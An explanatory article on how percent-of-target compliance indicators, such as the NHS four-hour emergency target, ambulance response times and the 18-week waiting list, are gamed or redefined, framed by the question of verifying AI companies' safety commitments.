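# How percent-of-target compliance indicators are gamed and redefined, and whether they can verify AI safety commitments

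## What a percent-of-target indicator is and how one can be met without better conduct

A percent-of-target indicator is a compliance measure that compares a percentage with a set number. A hospital that must see 95% of its emergency patients within four hours works under one, and so does a factory that reports what percentage of its planned output it delivered. Regulators and ministries like such figures because they are easy to publish and to compare across bodies. But a body can usually reach the number in several ways, some of which don't change its conduct. Economists were describing this problem in Soviet industry by the 1950s, and researchers have since found it in policing, schools and hospitals. It now matters for AI companies too, because several have made voluntary public promises about safety, and a percentage is one obvious way to check whether they keep them.

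### The parts of the indicator

In the early 2000s, England's National Health Service (NHS) used a percent-of-target indicator for hospital emergency departments. The unit counted was one patient's stay in the department. The pass line, meaning the limit that decides whether a single case counts as a success, was four hours. The numerator was the number of patients who got through within four hours, and the denominator was all the patients counted. The target, the percentage a hospital had to reach, was 90% from March 2003 and 98% from January 2005, according to Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* An NHS trust (the organisation that runs a hospital or ambulance service) that failed on a few key targets risked a published rating of zero stars, and its chief executive risked dismissal. The trusts themselves supplied much of the data used to judge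 them.

An exclusion is a rule or decision that removes a case from the denominator. The ambulance target of the same years required crews to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, so a call left the count once someone classed it as less urgent. The measurement period determines which dates count. The NHS checked waits for planned operations against its maximum at the end of March each year, so long waits in October did not breach the target.

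Each of these indicators is the number of cases that pass divided by the number counted, except the maximum wait, which in effect required 100% to pass. Such a share can't exceed 100%, and it doesn't show how far each case was from the threshold. A wait of four hours and one minute counts as a failure just as a wait until morning does.

The other form divides an amount achieved by an amount required, so the figure can exceed 100%. Soviet planners judged factories this way. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes a 1958 study of Soviet industry, according to which a wise director fulfilled the plan to 105% but never to 125%, because next year's plan would start from this year's result. No single case passes or fails in this form, so a surplus in one place can cover a shortfall in another. The result also depends heavily on the unit in which the planner states the amount.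 *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) gives the example of a nail factory that made its largest nails if the plan counted weight and its smallest if the plan counted items.

The required amount often depends on a baseline, the earlier level from which change is measured. Suppose a firm must cut its emissions by 20% from a baseline of 1,000 tonnes, and now emits 850. It has made 150 of the required 200 tonnes of cuts, or 75%. If the firm recalculates its baseline as 1,050 tonnes, the required cut becomes 210 tonnes and the achieved cut becomes 200. The indicator rises to about 95%, although the firm still emits 850 tonnes. Campbell had heard rumours that American remedial education programmes used the same trick, giving the opening test in a way that kept scores low so that the closing test would show a bigger gain.

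### One shortfall, five ways to close it

A body that handles 1,000 cases in a year, of which 900 pass, scores 90% and misses a target of 95%. It can meet the target in any of the following ways.

| What happens | Passes | Cases counted | Published percentage | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 95% |
| The body turns 50 failures into passes | 950 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
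| The body removes 53 failures from the count | 900 | 947 | 95% | 95% |
| The body adds 1,000 easy passes | 1,900 | 2,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Someone loosens the pass line until 50 more cases pass | 950 | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Someone cuts the target to 90% | 900 | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

Of the five routes, only turning failures into passes requires the body to handle any case better, and it can avoid even that by rewriting 50 records. Four of the routes produce the same published 95%. The last produces a lower figure but the same verdict, "target met". A reader cannot tell from the percentage which route the body took.

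The routes also differ in how many cases they require. If *N* is the number of cases counted, *P* the number of passes and *T* the target as a fraction, the body is *TN* − *P* passes short, here 950 − 900 = 50. It can close the gap by deleting (*TN* − *P*)/*T* failures, which is 52.6, rounded up to 53, or by adding (*TN* − *P*)/(1 − *T*) easy passes, which is 50/0.05 = 1,000.

At a 95% target, deleting a failed case closes 95% as much of the shortfall as correcting one, while padding takes twenty new passing cases for every missing pass. If the target rises to 98%, the body is short by 80 passes and would need 4,000 easy passes but only 82 deletions. A stricter target makes padding much harder, but it does not discourage deletion, which becomes nearly as effective per case as real correction as the target rises.

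### Gaming, falsification, redefinition and revision

None of the five routes is improper in itself. A body that removes 53 duplicate records has corrected its figures, and one that takes on 1,000 simple cases may be serving people who needed the service. Whether a change counts as abuse depends on whether it supports or undermines the indicator's purpose.

Gaming is raising the indicator by means that do not serve its purpose, whether or not they break a rule. It includes falsification, which is recording something that did not happen. Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, use a narrower definition that excludes outright fabrication. They compare gaming to tax avoidance, which exploits loopholes, and fabrication to tax evasion, which involves lying about income. They admit that the word has no universally accepted definition, and that what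 one person calls gaming another may call a sensible workaround. Their definition suits a study of officials' behaviour, but the wider one is more useful for reading a published percentage, because a 95% reached through loopholes misleads readers in the same way as a fabricated 95%.

Redefining an indicator means changing what it counts, its baseline, its pass line or its target. Many redefinitions are legitimate. The NHS shortened its maximum wait for a planned admission from 18 months in 2001 to 15, then 12, then 9 months by 2004, and each step made the test harder. Loosening an indicator can also be legitimate, for instance when the old pass line turns out to push staff into harmful choices. Legitimacy depends mostly on whether the overseer announces the change before the results are in, gives a reason related to the indicator's purpose, and keeps publishing figures on the old terms long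 enough for people to compare. If the overseer changes the terms after a miss becomes apparent and stops publishing the old series, outsiders can no longer tell whether performance changed.

It may be impossible to tell from the numbers alone which sort of change took place. Economists have used the "stock-flow adjustment", the yearly change in a government's debt minus its deficit, as a sign that a government is hiding spending. Hood and Piotrowska point out that Britain's figure rose sharply around the 2008 financial crisis because the government bought shares in collapsing banks, which added to its debt but not to its deficit. The policy was deliberate and transparent, but in the statistics it looked like an attempt to hide spending.

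### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

Two statements from the 1970s appear in almost every discussion of this subject. People often treat them as the same, but they make different claims.

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". The paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, examined Britain's troubles with the system of monetary control it had adopted in 1971. The law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when it is put under pressure "for control purposes". Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen.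 This history comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted online without a byline and apparently written by Goodhart. *Goodhart's law* describes the law as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It claims more than Goodhart's own wording because it drops his "tend to". A target can make a measure less reliable without making it worthless, and the size of the effect has to be checked case by case.

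Hood and Piotrowska explain one way the collapse happens. Before a reward is attached to a figure, the reported and true values are likely to agree. Afterwards, people have a reason to overstate the figure, or to understate it if it measures something unwelcome. Any change between the earlier and later figures then mixes a real change with a change in reporting, and an outsider cannot separate the two. This weakens the before-and-after comparison that a government uses to show that its target worked.

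Campbell's law is broader. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He called these two claims, that the indicator is corrupted and that the activity it measures is too, pessimistic laws. He applied them to "at least" the American scene and said his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

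Campbell's police example is in effect a percent-of-target case. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Drawing on the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's fieldwork, Campbell described officers who failed to record complaints, or delayed recording them until they had solved the crime. This shrinks the denominator and is hard to detect because nobody else keeps a list of complaints. Confessions could also raise the numerator. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they had not committed. This made the statistic wrong and also undermined justice, because burglars who confessed to more crimes served less time.

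Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census figures. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided jobs, money and power, while until recently the census had not been used for much. The comparison is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the stakes attached to a figure are a better guide to its reliability than the safeguards around it.

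### Governance by targets

Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government, developed these ideas into a general account of what must be true for a target regime to work. Bevan had run the office for information on healthcare performance at one of the NHS's inspectorates until 2003. In a target regime, they write, the centre specifies measurable results in advance, monitors performance against them, and ties rewards and penalties to what it measures. Such a regime rests on two assumptions.

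One assumption is that the measured part can stand for the whole, which Bevan and Hood call synecdoche. Some of what an overseer cares about has good measures, which they call "dials"; waiting times come close. A larger portion has only poor measures, or "tin openers", such as a hospital's crude death rate, which can justify an inquiry but not settle it. Much of the rest, including most of the clinical quality of care, has no usable data. The overseer also leaves some things out of its priorities altogether. A regime that rewards performance on the dials has to assume that everything else either doesn't matter or will be taken care of without targets.

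The other assumption is that problems of measurement and gaming stay small enough to ignore. Whether they do depends on who is being measured. Bevan and Hood sort providers into "saints", who report their own failings; "honest triers", who don't volunteer bad news but don't manipulate the data either; "reactive gamers", who share the overseer's goals but game the target when they have reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. A target regime can still work if only a few providers are of the last two types. But the target may create more of them, because an honest trier who sees a gamer get three stars learns that honesty is a disadvantage. The regime could also work despite gaming if good measures covered nearly everything important, but in health care they clearly don't.

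If the overseer doesn't know what mix of providers it is dealing with, then a report that a body has met its target is compatible with four situations:

1. All is well, in the measured and the unmeasured parts of the work alike.
2. The body did well where the overseer measures, at the price of unacceptably poor work where it doesn't.
3. The measured figures look fine, but the body's actions defeat the purpose of the target ("hitting the target and missing the point").
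4. The body missed the target and concealed the miss, by exploiting ambiguous definitions or by making up data.

Reported waiting times in England fell a great deal under the targets, and Bevan and Hood thought nobody would want to return to the earlier system. They did not conclude that governments should drop targets, but they complained that nobody could say how much of the fall was real.

All four situations assume that the indicator did not change. In a fifth, the pass line is loosened or the target is cut, and the body complies without misreporting or gaming anything because compliance now requires less. Usually only someone with authority over the indicator can make this change, and the overseer is not neutral. *Goodhart's law* notes that authorities who set a target often want to show that it was met, and may not intervene when they see the regulated body manipulating the result.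 Bevan and Hood raised a similar suspicion about the NHS, where no one systematically audited the data behind the ratings. They called this gap an "audit hole" and noted that a suspicious reader might think it was deliberate. A company that writes its own safety commitment, measures its own progress and can revise the terms is both the overseer and the regulated body.

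## Effort and records at the pass line

Since a near miss and a very long wait count as the same failure, a target draws effort to the cases closest to its pass line. Suppose a doctor in an English emergency department has time to speed up one patient's care by half an hour. One patient arrived an hour ago and will leave well within the four-hour target. Another will leave after four hours and ten minutes unless someone speeds things up. A third has already waited six hours. The half-hour may matter most to the third patient, but only speeding up the second can raise the hospital's percentage.

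False records follow the same logic. A clerk who takes a little over ten minutes off the second patient's recorded time turns a failure into a pass, and the lie is small and hard to spot. The third patient's record would need more than two hours taken off to pass. Bevan and Hood call such responses threshold effects, and add that an organisation doing better than the target has a reason to let its performance slip back towards it.

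### Pupils near the proficiency mark

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law that took effect in 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who scored above a proficiency mark. Chicago had introduced a similar scheme in 1996. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) examined test scores in the city's public schools around both reforms. After each one, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the least academically advantaged.

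Pupils in the middle might simply benefit most from any extra teaching, which would produce the same pattern. Neal and Schanzenbach could check this because the proficiency mark was stricter in some grades and years than in others. If teachers concentrate on pupils near the mark, the gains should move up or down the achievement range when the mark does. Their results suggest that teachers did shift attention towards pupils near whichever mark applied.

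The study covers one city and infers this from scores, because nobody recorded how teachers spent their time. Scores can also rise because pupils have practised for the test. Still, the weakest pupils could miss out without anyone falsifying anything.

### Ambulance times and the eight-minute spike

The target of 75% of ambulance responses within eight minutes dates from 1996. In 1999–2000, some English ambulance trusts still managed only about 40%. The government made it a key target in the star ratings for 2002–03, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70%.

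The other countries of the United Kingdom had the same target but no star ratings, so they offer a comparison. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that only England met the target. Services elsewhere missed it by margins so large that the English system would have publicly labelled them as failing. Bevan and Hamblin concluded that a performance measure changes behaviour when it can damage the reputation of those who do badly. The comparison is good evidence that the ratings raised *reported* performance. It can't show how much faster ambulances became, because managers whose reputations were at risk also had a reason to alter the recorded times.

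Bevan and Hood report that the Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS inspectorate, found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that staff had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls gradually, though unevenly, as response times lengthen past six, seven and eight minutes. Trusts that had corrected their times instead showed a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implied that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes.

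A spike just inside the target is more suspicious for ambulances than for hospitals. A doctor can choose to discharge a patient at three hours and 55 minutes, but an ambulance crew in traffic has little control over the exact minute it arrives. If an ambulance service really became faster, its whole distribution of response times should shift towards shorter times.

The absence of a spike doesn't show that a trust's percentage is reliable, because trusts also started the clock at different points. Starting it later takes the same amount of time off every call, which can raise the percentage a good deal without producing a spike. Altering only the calls between eight and nine minutes can add no more passes than there were calls in that range. This could lift a trust from just below 75% to just above, but it is unlikely to explain most of a climb from 40%.

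LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a later summary of Bevan's research, argues that targets with sanctions can work where the measure is accurate and hard to manipulate, and it gives ambulance response times as an example. The argument is reasonable, but the example is poor if a third of trusts had been correcting their times.

The eight-minute line also affected where ambulances waited for calls. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some trusts moved depots from rural areas to towns. A crew in town can reach many addresses in just under eight minutes, while a call from a remote farm will fail the test whether the crew takes 15 minutes or 25. Moving depots could lift a trust to 75%, but not much further, because the rural calls would still fail.

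For most conditions, eight minutes doesn't seem to mark a real medical boundary that might make such a shift worthwhile. Senedd Research's *Achieving emergency ambulance response targets in Wales* quotes the McClelland review of the Welsh service, which said speed mattered particularly for conditions such as cardiac arrest but found "little clinical evidence" for a blanket eight-minute target. England still kept its version for years. The National Audit Office's *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017) describes a target of 75% within eight minutes for two groups of urgent calls, one including strokes and heart attacks. NHS England announced new standards based on patients' clinical needs in July 2017, and Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times* (2025) reports that services have consistently missed them since early 2021.

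### The four-hour target and the bunching estimator

Reported waits in emergency departments also fell quickly. Bevan and Hood cite government auditors who found that 23% of patients spent more than four hours there in 2002, compared with 5.3% between April and June 2004. Officially, 96% of patients got through within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. The gap of 19 percentage points is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure falsification, because patients may misjudge how long they waited.

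Hospitals had several ways to meet the four-hour target. In surveys, doctors reported that managers drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed crews needed for other emergencies. An early study also found that recorded waits peaked at four hours, though much less sharply than ambulance response times had at eight minutes.

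By the 2010s the peak was very large. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013, when the target was 95%. In 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, while the average payment for treating an emergency patient was $140. Computer systems alerted doctors as patients approached the four-hour limit, for instance by changing the colour of the screen.

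The three economists had no reliable records from before the target, and every English hospital was subject to it, so they could not compare hospitals before and after the target or with and without it. Instead, they used a bunching estimator, a method economists developed to study how taxpayers respond to tax thresholds. It estimates what the distribution would have looked like without the line from the parts that the line should not affect.

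1. Group the visits into ten-minute bins by length of stay, and count the visits in each bin.
2. Mark out a window around the line in which the target may have changed people's waits. Gruber and colleagues started theirs at 180 minutes, where the shape of the distribution changed sharply.
3. Fit a smooth curve to the counts outside the window. They used a polynomial of order ten, meaning a curve of the form β₀ + β₁*w* + β₂*w*² + … + β₁₀*w*¹⁰, where *w* is the wait in minutes. Each bin inside the window gets its own separate term, so the spike can't pull the curve upwards.
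4. Extend the curve across the window. Its height at each bin is the predicted count without the target.
5. Subtract the predicted counts from the observed ones. The surplus before 240 minutes is the excess mass, and the shortfall after 240 minutes is the missing mass.

Patients who disappear from one side of the line must reappear on the other, so the number missing should equal the number added. Gruber and colleagues therefore adjusted the upper end of the window until the two matched, at 400 minutes.

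On this estimate, the target shortened the average visit by seven minutes. It shortened visits by 21 minutes, or 8%, among patients inside the window, and by an average of 59 minutes among those whose visits went from over four hours to under. These figures compare visits under the four-hour threshold with what they would be without it, given the same staff and computer systems. They don't measure the full change since the years before the target, when departments had fewer staff and different technology.

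The method assumes that waits outside the window are unaffected. The estimate would exaggerate the saving if doctors neglected patients who would have left within three hours in order to rush the others, and understate it if they hurried patients who turned out never to be at risk of a breach. Gruber and colleagues tested for neglect by checking whether new arrivals waited longer when many patients ahead of them were close to four hours. They found no special delay for new arrivals with expected waits under three hours, but they did find one for those with expected waits of three to four hours, and it was greatest for those closest to four. Doctors were taking time from new patients with long expected waits and giving it to patients about to breach, which is what a pass line would be expected to produce.

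### Telling faster care from altered records

A bunching estimator uses recorded times. If a patient leaves after four hours and 20 minutes but a clerk records three hours and 55, the count falls above four hours and rises below it, just as it would if a doctor had seen the patient sooner, and the estimate would include a 25-minute reduction in waiting. Wait times at a large American hospital showed no spike at four hours, which supports the view that the English target caused the spike in England, but doesn't show whether patients left sooner or staff recorded earlier times.

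Among other checks for altered records, Gruber and colleagues examined the final digit of each recorded wait. In honest data every digit should appear about equally often, whereas people who invent times tend to favour certain numbers. They concluded that less than 1% of records were likely to be miscoded. The final-digit test works against careless falsification, but staff who varied their invented times could pass it.

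They also pointed out that in 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points and faced fines and public criticism for it. If altering records had been easy and safe, those hospitals could have altered a few more to pass. This is a reasonable argument against large-scale falsification, but a weaker one against falsification in smaller amounts, since a hospital might alter some records and stop when more would look suspicious.

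The better evidence comes from outcomes that a clerk can't change by editing a time. Admissions to a ward, treatment costs and deaths also jump or dip around four hours. False times could produce part of that pattern too. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker and are more likely to need a bed, so recording their stays as just under four hours would raise the admission rate at that point without changing anyone's care. Gruber and colleagues call this a composition effect. They wanted to isolate the remainder, the distortion effect, in which the target changes what happens to a given patient.

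To separate the two, they calculated the rate to expect if only the mix of patients had changed:

expected rate = ρ × (rate for patients who would have left before four hours anyway) + (1 − ρ) × (rate for patients moved from after four hours)

Here ρ is the share of patients in the hour before the line who would have been there without the target, taken from the bunching estimate. Suppose that ρ is 70%, that 30% of those patients would normally be admitted, and that 50% of the patients the target moved into that hour would be. The expected admission rate for the hour is then 36%. If the hospital admits 40%, the extra four percentage points are a distortion effect.

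In the real data, the admission rate was 4.6 percentage points (12%) higher than expected, and the 30-day death rate was 0.4 percentage points (14%) lower than expected. Simply rewriting the times of a representative group of late patients would produce neither result. The published version, by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), reports the same 14% fall in deaths and the same 21-minute saving.

The estimate depends on the moved patients being representative. If hospitals picked healthier patients to move across the line, on paper or in reality, deaths would appear to fall even if care had not improved. Gruber and colleagues tested for this by applying their formula to characteristics that a hospital visit can't change. Age and arrival by ambulance showed no sign of selection. Medical history did, but the moved patients had slightly worse records of previous illness, which would make the estimated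 fall in deaths too small. Hospitals could still have selected patients on something that the data don't record.

These studies include no comparable analysis of outcomes for ambulances, and the case for falsification rests on the shape of the distribution and what the inspectors found. An independent record of times, such as a vehicle's location log, could help settle the question.

### Whether the four-hour target helped patients

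Both sides of the argument over the target have data to support them. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman used figures from all 155 hospital trusts in England and found dramatic improvements in waits between 2003 and 2006. They also looked for two kinds of harmful side effect that critics had predicted, and found no evidence of either. They define the first, effort substitution, as staff neglecting work that nobody measures. The second is gaming of the measured figure.

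Because this test covers every trust, it is stronger general evidence than the scattered reports of cancelled operations and waiting ambulances. Those practices may have been real but too rare or too brief to affect the national figures. But figures for whole trusts can hide what happens to the minority of patients near the line, and a test can only detect harm to things that someone recorded.

Gruber and colleagues did find that hospitals admitted additional patients near the pass line. These patients did not receive significantly more procedures or spend significantly longer in hospital, so many of the admissions seem to have been made mainly to stop the clock. Because hospitals receive a payment for each admission, the government's inpatient costs for the affected patients rose by about 5%.

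Gruber and colleagues made two comparisons to test whether the shorter wait or the extra hospital admissions saved lives, and both favour the shorter wait. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the most serious conditions had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but no larger rise in admissions. When the wards were full, there were far fewer extra admissions than on other days, but the time saved hardly changed and the fall in deaths stayed about the same. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main estimate because groups of patients differ in many ways. In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, the researchers acknowledge that the comparisons are not causal.

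Other research makes the explanation plausible. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports on a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. If the risk begins to rise at around five hours, a four-hour pass line directs effort to patients about to enter the dangerous period but not to those already in it.

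The fall in deaths was largest soon after the visit and had shrunk to about 3% after a year. Gruber and colleagues estimate a cost of $43,000 per year of life saved, assuming that the benefit lasts only one year and that no further costs follow. That is well under the usual American benchmark of about $100,000 and slightly above the British range of $28,000 to $42,000.

None of this measures the effect of the whole policy. Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* notes that large funding increases and improvement programmes accompanied the NHS targets, so the targets can't be credited with all of the fall in waits that followed. It also describes bullying and data manipulation under pressure to meet them. The bunching estimate avoids the funding problem because it compares patients under the same budget, but it therefore leaves out anything the target achieved by changing budgets, staffing or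 equipment.

Australia's experience is a reason for caution about the mortality result. Western Australia adopted a four-hour rule in 2009, and other states later joined a national version. Researchers compared linked records from 16 hospitals before and after the target was introduced. Open Forum reports that they found less overcrowding but could not determine whether fewer patients died within 30 days. Unlike the English study, the Australian one had data from before the target, but its comparison also reflects anything else that changed in those years.

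## Removing, adding and relabelling what is counted

England's four-hour target covers everyone who comes to an emergency department, and a hospital can't easily leave a visit out. England's target for planned treatment counts only people still waiting, so the percentage changes whenever someone leaves the list, whatever the reason. Some American water suppliers reached a required percentage by adding easy cases to the count, and some Chinese firms did so by moving ordinary expenses into a category that counts.

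### Removing patients from England's waiting list

The NHS Constitution, which sets out patients' rights, requires 92% of people waiting for non-emergency consultant-led treatment to have waited no more than 18 weeks since referral. The NHS last met that standard about a decade ago, and the Labour government elected in 2024 promised to meet it again by March 2029. *NHS backlog data analysis*, published by the BMA, the doctors' trade union, lists interim targets of 65% by March 2026 and 70% by March 2027.

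The unit counted is a pathway, meaning one referral of one patient. Someone waiting for both a hip operation and a cataract operation has two pathways. At the end of March 2026 there were about 7.1 million open pathways, belonging to about 6.0 million people, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment (RTT) waiting times data March 2026* (2026). The indicator is the percentage of open pathways that have been open for 18 weeks or less.

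Treatment closes a pathway, so a treated patient drops out of the calculation. Suppose the list holds 7.2 million pathways and 63% of them are within 18 weeks, which is close to England's position a month before the deadline. That makes 4,536,000 short waits and 2,664,000 long ones. To reach 65% with the same number of short waits, the list must shrink to 4,536,000/0.65, or about 6,978,000, which means removing about 222,000 long waits.

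| What happens | Within 18 weeks | All waiting | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4,536,000 | 7,200,000 | 63.0% |
| Hospitals treat 222,000 long waiters | 4,536,000 | 6,978,000 | 65.0% |
| Clerks delete 222,000 long waiters | 4,536,000 | 6,978,000 | 65.0% |
| Hospitals treat 222,000 short waiters | 4,314,000 | 6,978,000 | 61.8% |
| Doctors refer 412,000 extra patients | 4,948,000 | 7,612,000 | 65.0% |

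Under the emergency target, a hospital gains slightly more from treating a patient in time than from deleting the record of a late one. Under the 18-week target, treating a late patient and deleting the record raise the percentage by the same amount, because both take the patient off the waiting list, but deletion costs far less. Treating people who have waited less than 18 weeks lowers the percentage. A surge in referrals raises it temporarily, because new patients count as within the target until they have waited 18 weeks.

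Until 2015 hospitals also had to show that 90% of the patients they admitted for treatment had waited no more than 18 weeks. A hospital that operated on someone after a year recorded a failure, so clearing its backlog hurt its score. Judging hospitals only on the people still waiting solved that problem, but then removing a long waiter from the list for any reason would improve a hospital's score.

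### Unreported removals and the £33 payment

Each month hospitals report how many pathways they opened and how many they completed. Completion doesn't always mean treatment. A doctor may decide that none is needed, or the patient may decline it or die. Even with this broad definition, the reported figures don't add up to the change in the list. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* defines the difference:

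unreported removals = list at the start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at the end

In *18-weeks recovery stalls as admissions fall* (2026), the waiting-list analyst Rob Findlay compares this to checking a bank statement. In March 2026 hospitals opened 1,953,170 pathways and reported completing 1,711,407, so the list should have grown by about 242,000, but it shrank. In a House of Commons exchange that June, recorded in Hansard's *Waiting Lists* (2026), an opposition health spokesman put unreported removals in March at 350,000, up 100,000 from February. That would mean the list fell by about 108,000. He was wrong to describe the removals as people "wiped off the waiting list with no treatment", because the figure counts pathways and many of the patients had received treatment.

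Late paperwork is one cause of unreported removals. If a clerk discovers in March that a patient had an operation in January, the hospital takes the pathway off its list, but the operation won't appear among completed pathways unless the hospital revises its January figures. Duplicate records and missed first appointments can have the same effect. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, describe a more worrying possible cause. The electronic referral system drops patients from one of its lists after 180 days if nobody acts, but Watson and Fisher could not tell whether those patients became unreported removals or had never been on the official list.

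Most of the controversy concerns validation, in which staff check whether people on the list still need to be there. Some have recovered, paid for private treatment or moved abroad. Validation overlaps only partly with unreported removals, because a pathway can count as completed if staff close it in time for the monthly return.

Ministers have confirmed that in 2025–26 the NHS paid providers for extra validation, at £33 for each additional pathway closed above an agreed baseline, and that validation payments for the year came to £32.5 million. The shadow health secretary, Stuart Andrew, compiled their answers in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026). If the NHS paid the whole sum at that rate, it paid for about 986,000 closures. Yet the health department says it holds no central count of the pathways removed by validation.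 For a validation drive between April and June 2025, it gave only an estimate of about 250,000 more removals than in the same period a year earlier.

A payment per closure rewards mistaken removals as well as correct ones. *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes*, from the health charity the King's Fund, warns that hospitals may remove people who never received their letters. According to a figure it cites, 20% of people said an invitation had reached them after the date of the appointment. Official guidance requires a clinician to agree before a hospital returns a patient to the referring doctor, and requires a letter to the patient and their GP. Ministers' answers describe this guidance but don't show how often hospitals follow it, or how many patients later go back on the list.

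### The rush to 65%

The percentage rose from 59.7% in April 2025 to only 61.5% in January 2026, then to 62.6% in February and 65.3% in March, just enough to meet the target. Nuffield Trust's *Welcome news for Streeting as NHS target hit* (2026) calculated that 70% of the progress since April came in the last two months, and credited a push from staff and £120 million of short-term funding. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health managers, found that at 21 trusts the whole year's improvement came in March. Barry Mulholland, who runs a waiting-list consultancy, told the journal that normal improvement work was unlikely to produce this pattern, but that this "does not mean the gains are fake".

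Experts quoted in HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* attributed the "majority of the improvement" in March to a record number of unreported removals. According to a headline in *All articles by Rob Findlay*, the index of his HSJ columns, validation accounted for most but not all of the improvement in the waiting list. This is plausible for the length of the list, which would hardly have shrunk without the extra 100,000 removals.

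That claim looks too strong for the percentage. If those 100,000 pathways were put back on the list, and all of them had been open for more than 18 weeks, the result would be 64.4%. The increase in unreported removals since February therefore explains at most 0.9 of the month's rise of 2.7 percentage points, though hospitals may also have recorded extra validation removals as completed pathways. The increase could still have decided whether England reached 65%. England would have fallen short without the extra removals if somewhat more than half of the 100,000 were long waits.

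The list grew from 7.11 million to 7.22 million in April, according to Healthcare Management's *Waiting list progress stalls in April*. The increase doesn't show whether treatment or validation produced the March result, because a burst of overtime and a records clean-up can both bring forward closures that would have happened later. In October, Kirby (2026) reported in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* that the share within 18 weeks was still around 65%.

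### Routine housekeeping or a misleading figure

NHS England called the claim that removals explain the shorter list "completely misleading", in a statement quoted by Paul in *NHS 'removing patients from waiting lists'*. It added that unreported removals had fallen from 17% of all removals in 2019 to 14% in 2025. The comparison shows that hospitals didn't invent unreported removals to meet the 2026 target. But if the figure of 350,000 is right, the share was back up to 17% in March, and past removals don't explain why there were 100,000 more of them in the month of the deadline.

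NHS England also found that, among unreported removals in 2025 with a valid reason recorded, 49% of patients had started treatment, almost the same as the 50% for reported completions. But only 113,000 records had a valid reason, while ministers counted more than two million unreported removals between April and November alone. Hospitals that record reasons may also keep better lists than those that don't. A broader check linked removals to hospital records and found some inpatient or outpatient activity in at least 73% of cases, compared with at least 87% for reported completions. An appointment isn't necessarily the treatment the patient was waiting for, so the check can't show how many removals were mistaken.

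In the same figures, only about half of the completed pathways with a known reason ended because treatment began. This undercuts the health minister Karin Smyth's statement to the Commons that over 85% of removals were "a result of patient care", because her percentage is roughly the share of removals that hospitals report as completed pathways.

Analysts also disagree about how much of the list's fall since 2023 is due to removals. Watson and Fisher, writing for a joint project of two think tanks, the Nuffield Trust and the Health Foundation, found an average of about 245,000 unreported removals a month in the two years to March 2025. In May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals, which alone would have made the list grow. Watson and Fisher therefore concluded that reported activity could not explain the fall.

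But unreported removals were also common while the list was growing. Sky News therefore compared Labour's first 18 months in office with the previous 18, and found that removals had risen from 4.3 million to 4.6 million. It attributed 17% of the list's change of direction to this increase and the rest to more clinical activity. It also calculated that without the increase the list would have fallen by 110,000 instead of 330,000, so the extra removals account for two-thirds of the fall. Sky's comparison is better for judging whether something changed under Labour, while Watson and Fisher's is better for judging whether the NHS is treating people as fast as doctors refer them.

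Suspicion can also go further than the data support. The King's Fund cited November 2025, when the waiting list fell by a record 87,000 without a significant rise in activity, as a clear example of validation shortening the list. Findlay calculated the unreported removals for that month and found nothing unusual, although he warned that the data were too poor for firm conclusions.

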